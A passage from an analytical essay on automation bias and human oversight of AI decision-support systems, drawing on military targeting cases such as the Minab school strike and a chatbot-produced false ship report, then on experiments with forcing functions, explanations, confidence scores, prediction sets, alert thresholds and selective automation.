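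The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, as summarised by Military Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

American records did not keep up. Bloomberg later reconstructed the Pentagon's internal investigation from officials' accounts, and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express summarises Bloomberg's report. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

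Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also relays Bloomberg's report, cites officials as saying that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools to look for such problems.

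If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission. They assumed the record was sound because they saw no warning, while the company that supplied the system did not consider such warnings its job. Each side could believe that someone else was checking the age of the data.

More reviewers would not necessarily have helped. If three people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch about 94%. But three people who read the same outdated record will probably all conclude the building is military. Allegheny's call workers could look up the correct records, but anyone reviewing the Minab site needed the 2019 note, a recent satellite image or the school's website, and a reason to look for any of these.

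Several claims about the role of AI in the strike have circulated, with different degrees of support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The target record was out of date | Separate accounts from CNN's and Bloomberg's sources, and from former officials |
| Maven recommended the site as a target | Bloomberg's report of the unpublished investigation |
| Staff relied on Maven to flag old data | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
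| Maven malfunctioned | No public evidence, and Palantir denies it |
| AI ordered the strike without human approval | No reporting establishes this, and Central Command says people make the final decisions |

The second row comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, we would learn little from that alone. A commander who approves a site because it is listed in the database as a base has formal authority over the decision but doesn't know what he is deciding.

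Some former officials have argued that AI was not to blame at all. Albergotti (2026) reported this view in March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and Military Times gives their reason, that people had supplied Maven with stale data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a related criticism from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, who said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could hardly find people for the work.

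Stale data and over-reliance can both be causes, since relying on a system to catch old data does harm only when the data are old. The same kind of error happened long before Maven. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because officials had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The US government later said that its databases lacked the embassy's correct location and that its reviewers had not noticed.

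The United States might therefore well have struck the school even without Maven. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. As a result, fewer people had less time to find the mistake. It remains unclear how much Maven contributed to that pace, and whether anyone would have looked at a new image of the site if the pace had been slower.

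The Pentagon has not published an answer. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the findings to be released in July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the investigation report was nearly finished but would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not explained the cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that cites The Atlantic.

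The most detailed official finding so far comes from the UN-backed mission, which reported to the Human Rights Council. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. The report is not binding, and a finding about the legality of an attack doesn't establish how the people who planned it used their software.

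### A false report about a Chinese ship

In Minab the system passed on an old human error, but in another incident during the same war an AI system apparently created the error. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) described for CNN an intelligence report that circulated through the American military that spring, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

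Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how the report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

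Four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called the analyst's report "entirely false". CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that had supplied the underlying information answered CNN's questions. Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN's anonymous sources.

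The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague who saw the chatbot's answer on the analyst's screen would have known where it came from and might have asked for the evidence. But readers of the finished report saw a familiar format that normally means a trained person has assessed the sources. March and Simon's point about conclusions being passed on without their evidence is especially relevant here, because many readers could not have looked at the intercepted signals.

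Such a report can also seem better supported than it is. If three other offices repeat its claim in their own briefings, a commander who receives all four documents may think four teams agree, when all of them depend on one chatbot's answer. Intelligence services call this circular reporting, and it leads to the same double counting as correlation neglect.

A closer look exposed the mistake in time. That fits the economic models, in which people check more carefully when more is at stake, and here boarding a Chinese ship could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers. But the closer look came very late, and a false report on a smaller matter might never get one. Undetected errors are therefore likely to be in the routine intelligence that staff use every day.

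CNN's sources describe conditions that make such errors more likely. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials said that different parts of the government use different tools and that there is no single standard for verifying their output. Some said AI had put analysts under pressure to work faster. One source said chatbots had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence community.

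Several sources also thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. This seems to conflict with the West Point results, where young cadets who knew a lot about AI resisted bad advice fairly well. The sources gave impressions rather than measurements and may be wrong. But the cadets also had an easier way to check the advice, since they could compare a picture of a plane with a guide in a few seconds. An analyst who wants to verify a claim about a ship's cargo may have to read the manifest, the signals and the technical literature, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

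### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known account of people approving targets within seconds is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article in +972 magazine about Lavender, a system Israel used in its war in Gaza. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Abraham reported that officers mainly checked that the person was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake.

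The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the original account. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation in the Washington Post, they write that the claim that operators had only seconds for each name was probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. They make this point in a footnote and say the controversy is outside the scope of their paper, so their judgement does not settle the dispute. The records that would show how long officers spent on each name are secret.

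The length of the list alone would not have forced anyone to work so fast. Reviewing 37,000 names at 15 minutes each would take 9,250 hours, or about 39 days for 20 people working 12-hour shifts. If officers did spend only seconds on a name, someone must have wanted the approvals sooner or assigned too few people to the work.

The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because the level of confidence that commanders accept affects the work of everyone who reviews the results. Suppose a strict threshold produces 1,000 names, of which 50 are wrong. A commander lowers it and gets another 1,000, of which 200 are wrong. The share of errors rises from 5% to 12.5%, and unless the commander adds staff, officers have half as much time to review each name. The commander's decision would then cause the officers to miss more errors even if they worked as carefully as before.

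## Designing what the system shows and when

Designers of a decision-support system influence how users direct their attention by choosing whether a recommendation appears before or after the user has looked at the case, what evidence comes with it, and when an alert may interrupt. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

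Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the evidence against a system's advice from people who see that evidence and follow the advice anyway. A display that makes the evidence easy to find may help an officer who never opens the payslip, but one who has read it and still defers to the system needs a reason to doubt the system.

Every device also uses some of the attention it is supposed to protect. For the benefits officer with 60 claims a day, an extra minute per claim adds up to an hour a day, enough time for three full checks.

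### Asking for a judgement first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes a person think about a case before she can accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses this way. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such steps reduce over-reliance on AI. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

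Some participants immediately saw the system's suggestion with an explanation, and some of these also saw how confident the system was whenever it was unsure. Others faced one of three forcing steps. They had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The results for picking out the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
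|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people given these steps still did much worse than people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three steps, so asking for an answer first had no clear advantage over a plain delay.

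Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with a forcing step seem to have rejected more good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. If both groups kept behaving this way, forcing steps would improve accuracy only with a system that was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. At a 5% error rate, they would lower accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The five-point gap could be due to chance, but an agency with an accurate system should test for it among its own users.

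In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but that difference was not statistically significant. These figures are too weak to fully support the researchers' report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Individuals who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Good designs may be unpopular, or trusting people may like the system and follow its mistakes. Either way, user satisfaction is a poor guide to which display works.

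The steps also helped participants who enjoy mental effort more than they helped the rest. Among those who enjoy it, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

A 30-second wait on each claim would take the benefits officer half an hour a day, and she might spend it looking at her phone instead of the claim. If she had to form her own view first and this took three minutes per claim, she would have 240 minutes left, enough for 12 full checks instead of 21. She might also form a poor view and then stick to it, like the officer who trusted her quick looks too much. Asking for a judgement first therefore makes most sense where the system is often wrong and the user has enough skill and time to do better.

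Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing steps with people reviewing a language model's output. For each of five writing tasks, 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft produced beforehand with GPT-4o. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

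People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. Those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often, even though users rated that question as more helpful. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who had no forcing step, so the experiment did not reproduce the clear benefit that Buçinca and colleagues found. Timing may be one reason, since Ghosh and colleagues' participants saw the AI's work before the forcing step, while all three steps in the meal experiment delayed the advice.

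Ghosh and colleagues' adjusted analysis adds to the doubt. It reverses the four groups' accuracy ranking, putting the assumptions group last, and makes open-minded thinkers appear less accurate. A mistake in coding the outcome could explain this pattern, but the paper doesn't establish whether this happened.

### Explanations that shorten a check

An explanation helps a user catch errors only if she compares it with the evidence. When checking takes as long as deciding the case herself, she has little reason to check. Buçinca and colleagues note that people may then treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

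Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, where tracing a suggested route is much quicker than finding one. The difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake also affected over-reliance.

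By the same reasoning, the benefits officer skips a full check of a 97% accurate system, because it would prevent 1.8 units of harm but take effort equivalent to 2.4. If the system listed each figure it used, with a link to the page it came from, a check might take only five minutes, or 0.6 units. If she still found 60% of errors, checking would be worthwhile, and wrong decisions would fall from 3% to 1.2%. Checking all 60 claims would take 300 of her 420 minutes. But if the explanation read only "income above the limit", a five-minute check might find 10% of errors. She would be right to skip it, since it would prevent 0.3 units of harm for 0.6 units of effort.

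An explanation that links its figures to their sources can still fail when the error lies outside the explanation. If a payslip is forged, an officer who follows the link will see that the figures match, but not that the payslip is forged. If the system overlooked a letter on page 40, the officer can verify every figure in the explanation and still reach the wrong decision.

Language models write fluent explanations for almost any answer, which weakens the case for showing those explanations to users. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer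 even when it was no more accurate. The explanations in the maze experiments were easier to check, which may be why those results seem to contradict these. A person can trace a marked route in seconds but may have to look up every fact in a paragraph of prose.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes a second or two to read and can help the officer decide which recommendations need a much longer full check. A full check is worth her time only when the chance of error is above 4%, so she should check any recommendation with a score below 96% and accept the rest. The system's overall average hid the higher error rate among self-employed claimants, but with a separate score for each claim, she could concentrate on them.

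This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations scored at 90% are right, and likewise for every other score. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the raw scores of neural networks are often not calibrated. An officer who trusts inflated scores will skip checks that she should make.

Calibrated scores also let people with different stakes use the same number differently. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions online. If the system assigns a moderate probability to a rare but deadly disease, she may send the patient straight to a specialist, even though something harmless is more likely.

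The experimental evidence is less encouraging than this reasoning. In the meal experiment, people who saw the system's confidence did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse when the AI gave a middling probability. However, a 2010 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found that automation bias tends to increase when users aren't told how confident the system is in each case.

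The wording of a language model's answer can signal how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately which answers were likely to be right. Designers may therefore help users more by including wording such as "I am not sure" where the model's confidence is low than by showing a percentage beside a confidently worded answer.

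### Short lists of likely answers

A prediction set is a list of likely answers that is short when the system's confidence is fairly high and longer when it is lower. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, sets the length so that the list contains the right answer in a specified share of cases, such as 90%.

Suppose the benefits system has to suggest why a claimant's stated income differs from tax records. The designers take 99 past claims with known explanations. For each, they subtract from 1 the probability that the system gave to the true explanation. They sort the results and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that result is 0.88, then for each new claim the system will list every explanation to which it gives a probability of at least 12%.

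For a new claim, the system assigns a probability of 50% to a late payslip, 30% to a second job, 15% to a typing mistake and 5% to fraud. It lists only the three most likely explanations, which gives the officer fewer to investigate but omits fraud, the possibility with the most serious consequences.

Hullman and colleagues warn that the 90% guarantee holds on average, not for the particular claim in front of the officer. If lists contained the truth for 97% of the 50 employees she sees in a day but for only 55% of the 10 self-employed people, the average would still be 90%. The guarantee also requires new claims to resemble past ones, so a change in the housing rules could invalidate it. A plain list doesn't show which item is most credible, so the officer has to find her own way of choosing.

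*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people labeling easy images were no more accurate with prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels, than with the system's single best guess, and were sometimes less accurate. The lists had some advantage on images unlike those the system had learned from, especially when the lists were short.

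Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, required people to choose an answer from the system's list. Their study of 2,751 people suggests that this can produce better results than letting them pick any answer. But in a benefits decision, a user who correctly suspected fraud could not say so if fraud was not on the list, which would be hard to defend.

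These experiments used images with a fixed set of possible labels. A chatbot's free-text answer has no such set, so designers can't easily apply the same method to it.

### When an alert should interrupt

An alert is worth showing if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the burden of responding to it, including the interruption to other work. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel set out this approach in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), weighing the expected harm from an interruption against the expected harm from delay.

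Suppose designers can set a stricter threshold for the fraud system described earlier, so that it flags fewer claims of both kinds:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | The extra alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Honest claims flagged | 495 | 99 | 396 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 41% | 5% |
| Harm prevented by checking one alert | 9.2 | 24.9 | 2.9 |

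With the loose threshold, the average alert is well worth checking, but checking each extra alert prevents only 2.9 units of harm and takes 2.4 units of effort. If an interruption adds 1.2 units because the officer loses her place in a difficult file, these extra alerts do more harm than good. If they wait in a list until she has finished the file, they are barely worth checking on a quiet day. On a full day, she would do slightly better to spend the 20 minutes checking an ordinary recommendation from a 95% accurate system, because that check prevents 3 units of harm.

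The case for the strict threshold becomes much stronger if frequent false alarms make her stop reading alerts. Suppose she closes 60% of alerts unread at the loose threshold but checks all of them at the strict one. She would check 36 flagged frauds in the first case and 70 in the second. Since a check exposes 60% of frauds, she would catch about 22 at the loose threshold and 42 at the strict one.

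A stricter threshold also makes the absence of an alert less reassuring, because 30 frauds now go unflagged instead of 10. Officers need to know this, or they will keep treating unflagged claims as they did before. A designer who sets the threshold by staff time alone may also overlook harm to people outside the office. If the alert warns of a wrongful refusal that could leave a family homeless, a 5% chance may be enough to justify any interruption.

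Mozannar and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to a language model that suggests code, in *When to Show a Suggestion?* Using records from 535 programmers, they predicted which suggestions a programmer would reject and estimated that a system could hide many of them. They also found that choosing suggestions by how likely people were to accept them could lower their quality. An agency that tuned its alerts to officers' past dismissals would face a similar problem, because it would hide the kinds of alert that officers had dismissed out of habit as well as the useless ones.

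### Where the data came from and how old they are

A recommendation can follow correctly from data that are no longer true. A system could show the source and date of a claimant's income beside the figure, such as "employer's payslip, March 2025". This is quick to read and helps the officer see what to ask for. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend building "defeaters" into decision support. Philosophers use the term for a reason to give up a belief, and an old date can be one.

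The American military's changes to Maven after the Minab school strike show how much harder this is in a large organisation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

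Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. In Minab, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to ask unless they had already compared the images themselves. An automatic flag can give reviewers a reason to ask without first making that comparison.

The date of the evidence is more useful to show than the date of the last review. According to The Decoder, staff had reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the database, and the imagery was reportedly seven years old. A label with the last review date could have made the record look current. If 2% of buildings changed their use each year, a description based on one-year-old images would be wrong 2% of the time, and one based on seven-year-old images about 13% of the time.

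Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. The main one dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and The Decoder reports that its replacement is years behind schedule. An analyst who finds an error in Maven therefore has to get someone to correct it at the source, or the next user may see the same false record. One uncorrected record could mislead many people, since a Pentagon official puts the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

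The new flags could also encourage errors of omission. Some staff reportedly expected such warnings even before Maven gave them, and now that it does, they have more reason to assume that an unflagged record is current. If reviewers used to find 50 of every 100 outdated records, but now stop looking because the software flags 40, then 60 will get through instead of 50. The Yeshiva World's account gives no detection rate for the flags and doesn't establish that analysts now see the source and age of each item. It reports that some defence officials and outside experts still fear deadly errors from old data.

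Sources also matter for language-model advice. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, as saying that poor analysts have always neglected to question their data, and that with AI they have "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". If a label had stayed attached to the false report about the Chinese ship, readers could have learned from it that a chatbot had produced the central claim.

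Some experimental evidence supports showing sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when it provided sources. They also relied less on these answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, so a designer who removes those inconsistencies may also remove a useful warning.

### When easier reading stops the search

Most of these devices make advice easier to understand, but Chen and colleagues warn that this can lead to worse decisions because people stop looking for further evidence. An officer who quickly understands a half-page summary may see no reason to open the file, even if it would have told her more.

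Making the summary slightly harder to read might not send the officer back to the file. Chen and colleagues found that as advice becomes harder to interpret, a person may take in less of it and still not resume their own search. Suppose the officer would learn 85% of the relevant facts from the file and 75% from a clear summary. She might learn only 55% from a dense summary, but that could still be enough that reading the file seems not worth the effort. She would go back to the file and learn 85% only if the summary became so laborious that she ignored it.

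Chen and colleagues therefore recommend watching what people do after they receive advice, to see whether brief recommendations, confidence flags and summaries of explanations discourage useful tests, record reviews or verification. The benefits agency could give the summary to half its officers and record how often each group opens the files. Independent reviewers could then decide a sample of the same claims from the full evidence. If officers with the summary opened fewer files but made no more mistakes, the summary would have saved them time without harming claimants. If they made more mistakes, the agency could keep the summary and add a list of the documents it leaves out, to give officers a reason to check further.

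The figures for extra time in this table are estimates for the benefits officer. The effects come from the experiments where there are any, and otherwise from the reasoning above.

| Device | Time cost | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first, or a delay before advice | 30 seconds to several minutes per claim | Falls, but remains high | May rise | Moderate: one experiment with a clear effect on wrong advice, but no overall gain |
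| Questions about a language model's plan | A minute or more per plan | Depends on the question, with no significant gain over asking nothing | No significant change | Weak: one experiment with conflicting analyses |
| Explanation that is quick to verify | A few minutes, but less than a full check | Falls when checking is much easier than redoing the task | Little tested | Moderate: five experiments, all with mazes |
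| Fluent explanation from a language model | Reading time | Rises | Falls | Moderate: one controlled experiment, with related findings on users' confidence |
| Confidence score | Seconds | Can fall if scores are calibrated and users act on them | Can fall under the same conditions | Mixed |
| Prediction set | Seconds to read, longer to choose from | May fall on unfamiliar cases | Unclear | Moderate for labelling images, weak for office work |
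| Stricter alert threshold | Saves time | Users may trust silence too much | Users may dismiss fewer true alerts | Strong as arithmetic, weak as evidence of behaviour |
| Source of the data | Seconds, plus any follow-up | Falls for language-model answers | Unclear | Moderate: one controlled experiment |
| Age of the data | Seconds, plus any follow-up | Should fall if the date is that of the evidence | May rise if old data are usually still right | Weak: plausible after Minab, but untested there |

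## Dividing cases, time and audits between people and machines

Better displays help an officer with the claim on her screen, but she still has only 420 minutes for 60 claims. Her agency may gain more by choosing which claims she spends those minutes on. It also has to decide how many automated processes one person can supervise, and how to keep people looking for errors they rarely find.

### Checking the doubtful claims

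Suppose the system makes high-confidence recommendations on 40 of the day's claims, of which 1% are wrong, and low-confidence recommendations on the other 20, of which 15% are wrong. The officer can then expect 0.4 + 3.0 = 3.4 wrong recommendations a day. As before, she has time for 21 full checks, each with a 60% chance of finding an error if there is one.

| Claims she checks | Errors left |
|---|---|
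| None | 3.4 |
| 21 at random | 2.7 |
| The 20 uncertain ones | 1.6 |

By choosing the uncertain claims, she removes 1.8 errors instead of 0.7, with one fewer check. Uncertain claims may be harder to check. If each took 30 minutes, she could check only 14, but that would still leave just 2.1 errors.

The gain depends entirely on how well the confidence scores predict errors. If they are uninformative, the 20 "uncertain" claims have the same error rate as all the others, about 5.7%, and checking them leaves 2.7 errors, the same as random checks. If the system gives high confidence to wrong recommendations on forged payslips, so that 7% of its confident recommendations and only 3% of its uncertain ones are mistaken, checking the uncertain claims leaves 3.0 errors, more than random checks would.

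So far she formally decides all 60 claims. Under selective automation, the system decides the 40 for which its confidence is high and sends her the other 20. If she would have signed those 40 without reading them, at a minute each, this saves her 40 minutes, enough for two full checks.

### Finding the right dividing line

In the officer's example we know the error rates and her detection rate. A real agency also has to allow for the ways people respond to advice, such as working less when the system seems sure or overrating their own opinion. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment was designed to find the best division of work without explaining any of that behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues call their method a *sufficient-statistic* approach, because a single curve contains everything the designer needs to know about the people. For yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

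1. Calibrate the AI's probabilities against cases with known answers.
2. Show people these probabilities and record how often they answer correctly at each one. This gives the curve, *V*(*x*), where *x* is the probability shown.
3. Work out how often the AI would be right alone. If it gives a probability of *x*, that is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.
4. Let the AI decide wherever it would be right more often than *V*(*x*), and send people the other cases.
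5. Use the shape of the curve to decide what to tell people about the cases they get. If the curve is convex, showing them the exact probability is best. If it bulges upwards somewhere, a vaguer message may work better there.

In the first round, people did better than the AI only when the AI gave a probability between 33% and 69%. The curve was also roughly convex, so the best policy was to automate all cases outside that range and show people the AI's probability for all cases inside it.

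Agarwal and colleagues then tested this policy and four others on new participants. Before this second round began, they added its plan to their public registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Each participant worked under all five policies. The times below are averages over all statements, with automated statements counted as zero. The first row is a calculation, included for comparison.

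| Who decides | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of only three probabilities | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
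| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

Selective automation was the most accurate approach and took less than half as much of people's time as having them decide everything. For an agency short of attention, the time saved may matter more than the two or three extra right answers per hundred.

Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. By definition, the AI's predictions are uncertain in these cases, so its probability gives people little help. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a formula combining people's stated probabilities with the AI's in the best possible way would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly more than the best policy they tested. An agency that adopts selective automation may therefore gain little from an elaborate display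 for the remaining cases.

The predictions from the first round were within 1.6 points of the results for every policy. They were furthest off for people working without the AI's probability, who did better than expected, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for people. This suggests that selective automation leaves people with the harder cases, so an agency shouldn't assume that people will work as fast as before.

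The method also assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer produced it. This assumption can fail when the person and the system have the same information. Suppose a benefits officer can tell exactly what the system can. If the system gives a claim a 50% chance of being valid, she can do no better and is right half the time. But if the designer puts the same "50%" label on a mixture of claims that the system rates as certainly valid and certainly invalid, she can tell them apart and is always right. In the experiment, the participants' own assessments had little in common with the AI's. A benefits officer and her system read the same file, so her agency would have to test the assumption before relying on the result.

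Dividing cases between people and AI also helps less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people should have decided 45.5% of statements with GPT-4o, but should decide only 13.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. The gain from involving people, compared with full automation, falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. On most of the statements left to them, people would be only slightly better than the AI.

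### When a person should decide anyway

Some people would object to automating refusals of housing support even if the system were more accurate than any officer. A claimant may want to explain circumstances that the file doesn't mention, and to have someone answer for the decision. Agarwal and colleagues allow for such a preference, and their results give an idea of how much accuracy might be lost by following it. Accuracy was 2.6 points lower when people had to decide every statement than under the best policy.

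Society may reasonably make that sacrifice, but it should get something in return. An officer who signs 40 refusals and approvals without reading them gives nobody a hearing. A more useful compromise would be to automate only high-confidence approvals and have the officer read every proposed refusal.

Suppose six of the 40 confident recommendations are refusals. If she fully checks those six, she has time for 15 of the 20 uncertain claims, and about 2.0 errors remain each day instead of 1.6. The six refusals contain very few errors, so accuracy alone wouldn't justify checking them. The agency would accept two extra errors a week so that a person considers each case before anyone loses support.

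### How many systems can one person supervise?

Once software runs by itself for long stretches, one person can look after several systems. Researchers in robotics call the number that she can manage *fan-out*, a term from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, give the formula as:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

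Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long she needs to restore its performance. If a drone can fly safely by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of her attention, she can manage ten such drones, because attending to the other nine takes the nine minutes that the first can fly alone.

This works only if the drones take turns. In practice two may need her at once, and she may not notice that a third has gone off course. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated vehicles, and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the formula:

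fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + time in the queue + time before she notices) + 1.

The interaction time already includes any time a drone waits while she works on it, for example while she plans a new route. If each problem waits half a minute in the queue and goes unnoticed for another minute and a half, her limit falls from ten drones to 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in a simulation that accounting for the time vehicles wait for the operator's attention cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could supervise by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even when vehicles needed a person only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

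Faults can be even harder to notice in office software. A drone that is off course appears in the wrong place on a map, but a benefits system that has lost its link to tax records may go on producing recommendations at the usual rate. Suppose each automated queue runs properly for 20 working days on average and takes an officer one day to fix. She can manage 21 queues under the simple formula, but only five under the corrected one if she takes four days to notice a fault. An alarm that cut this delay to one day would raise the number to 11, even if the software failed just as often and she took just as long to fix it.

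Queues also grow much faster than workload. In the simplest mathematical model, where requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, the average wait is:

time per request × share of the day she is busy ÷ share she is free.

If each request takes 20 minutes, the average wait is 20 minutes when the person handling them is busy half the time, 80 minutes when she is busy 80% of the time and three hours when she is busy 90% of the time. A benefits officer can fill her whole day with checks because most claims can wait until tomorrow. Someone who has to respond to urgent alarms needs spare time, and a manager who treats that time as waste and gives her more systems to monitor will lengthen the delays.

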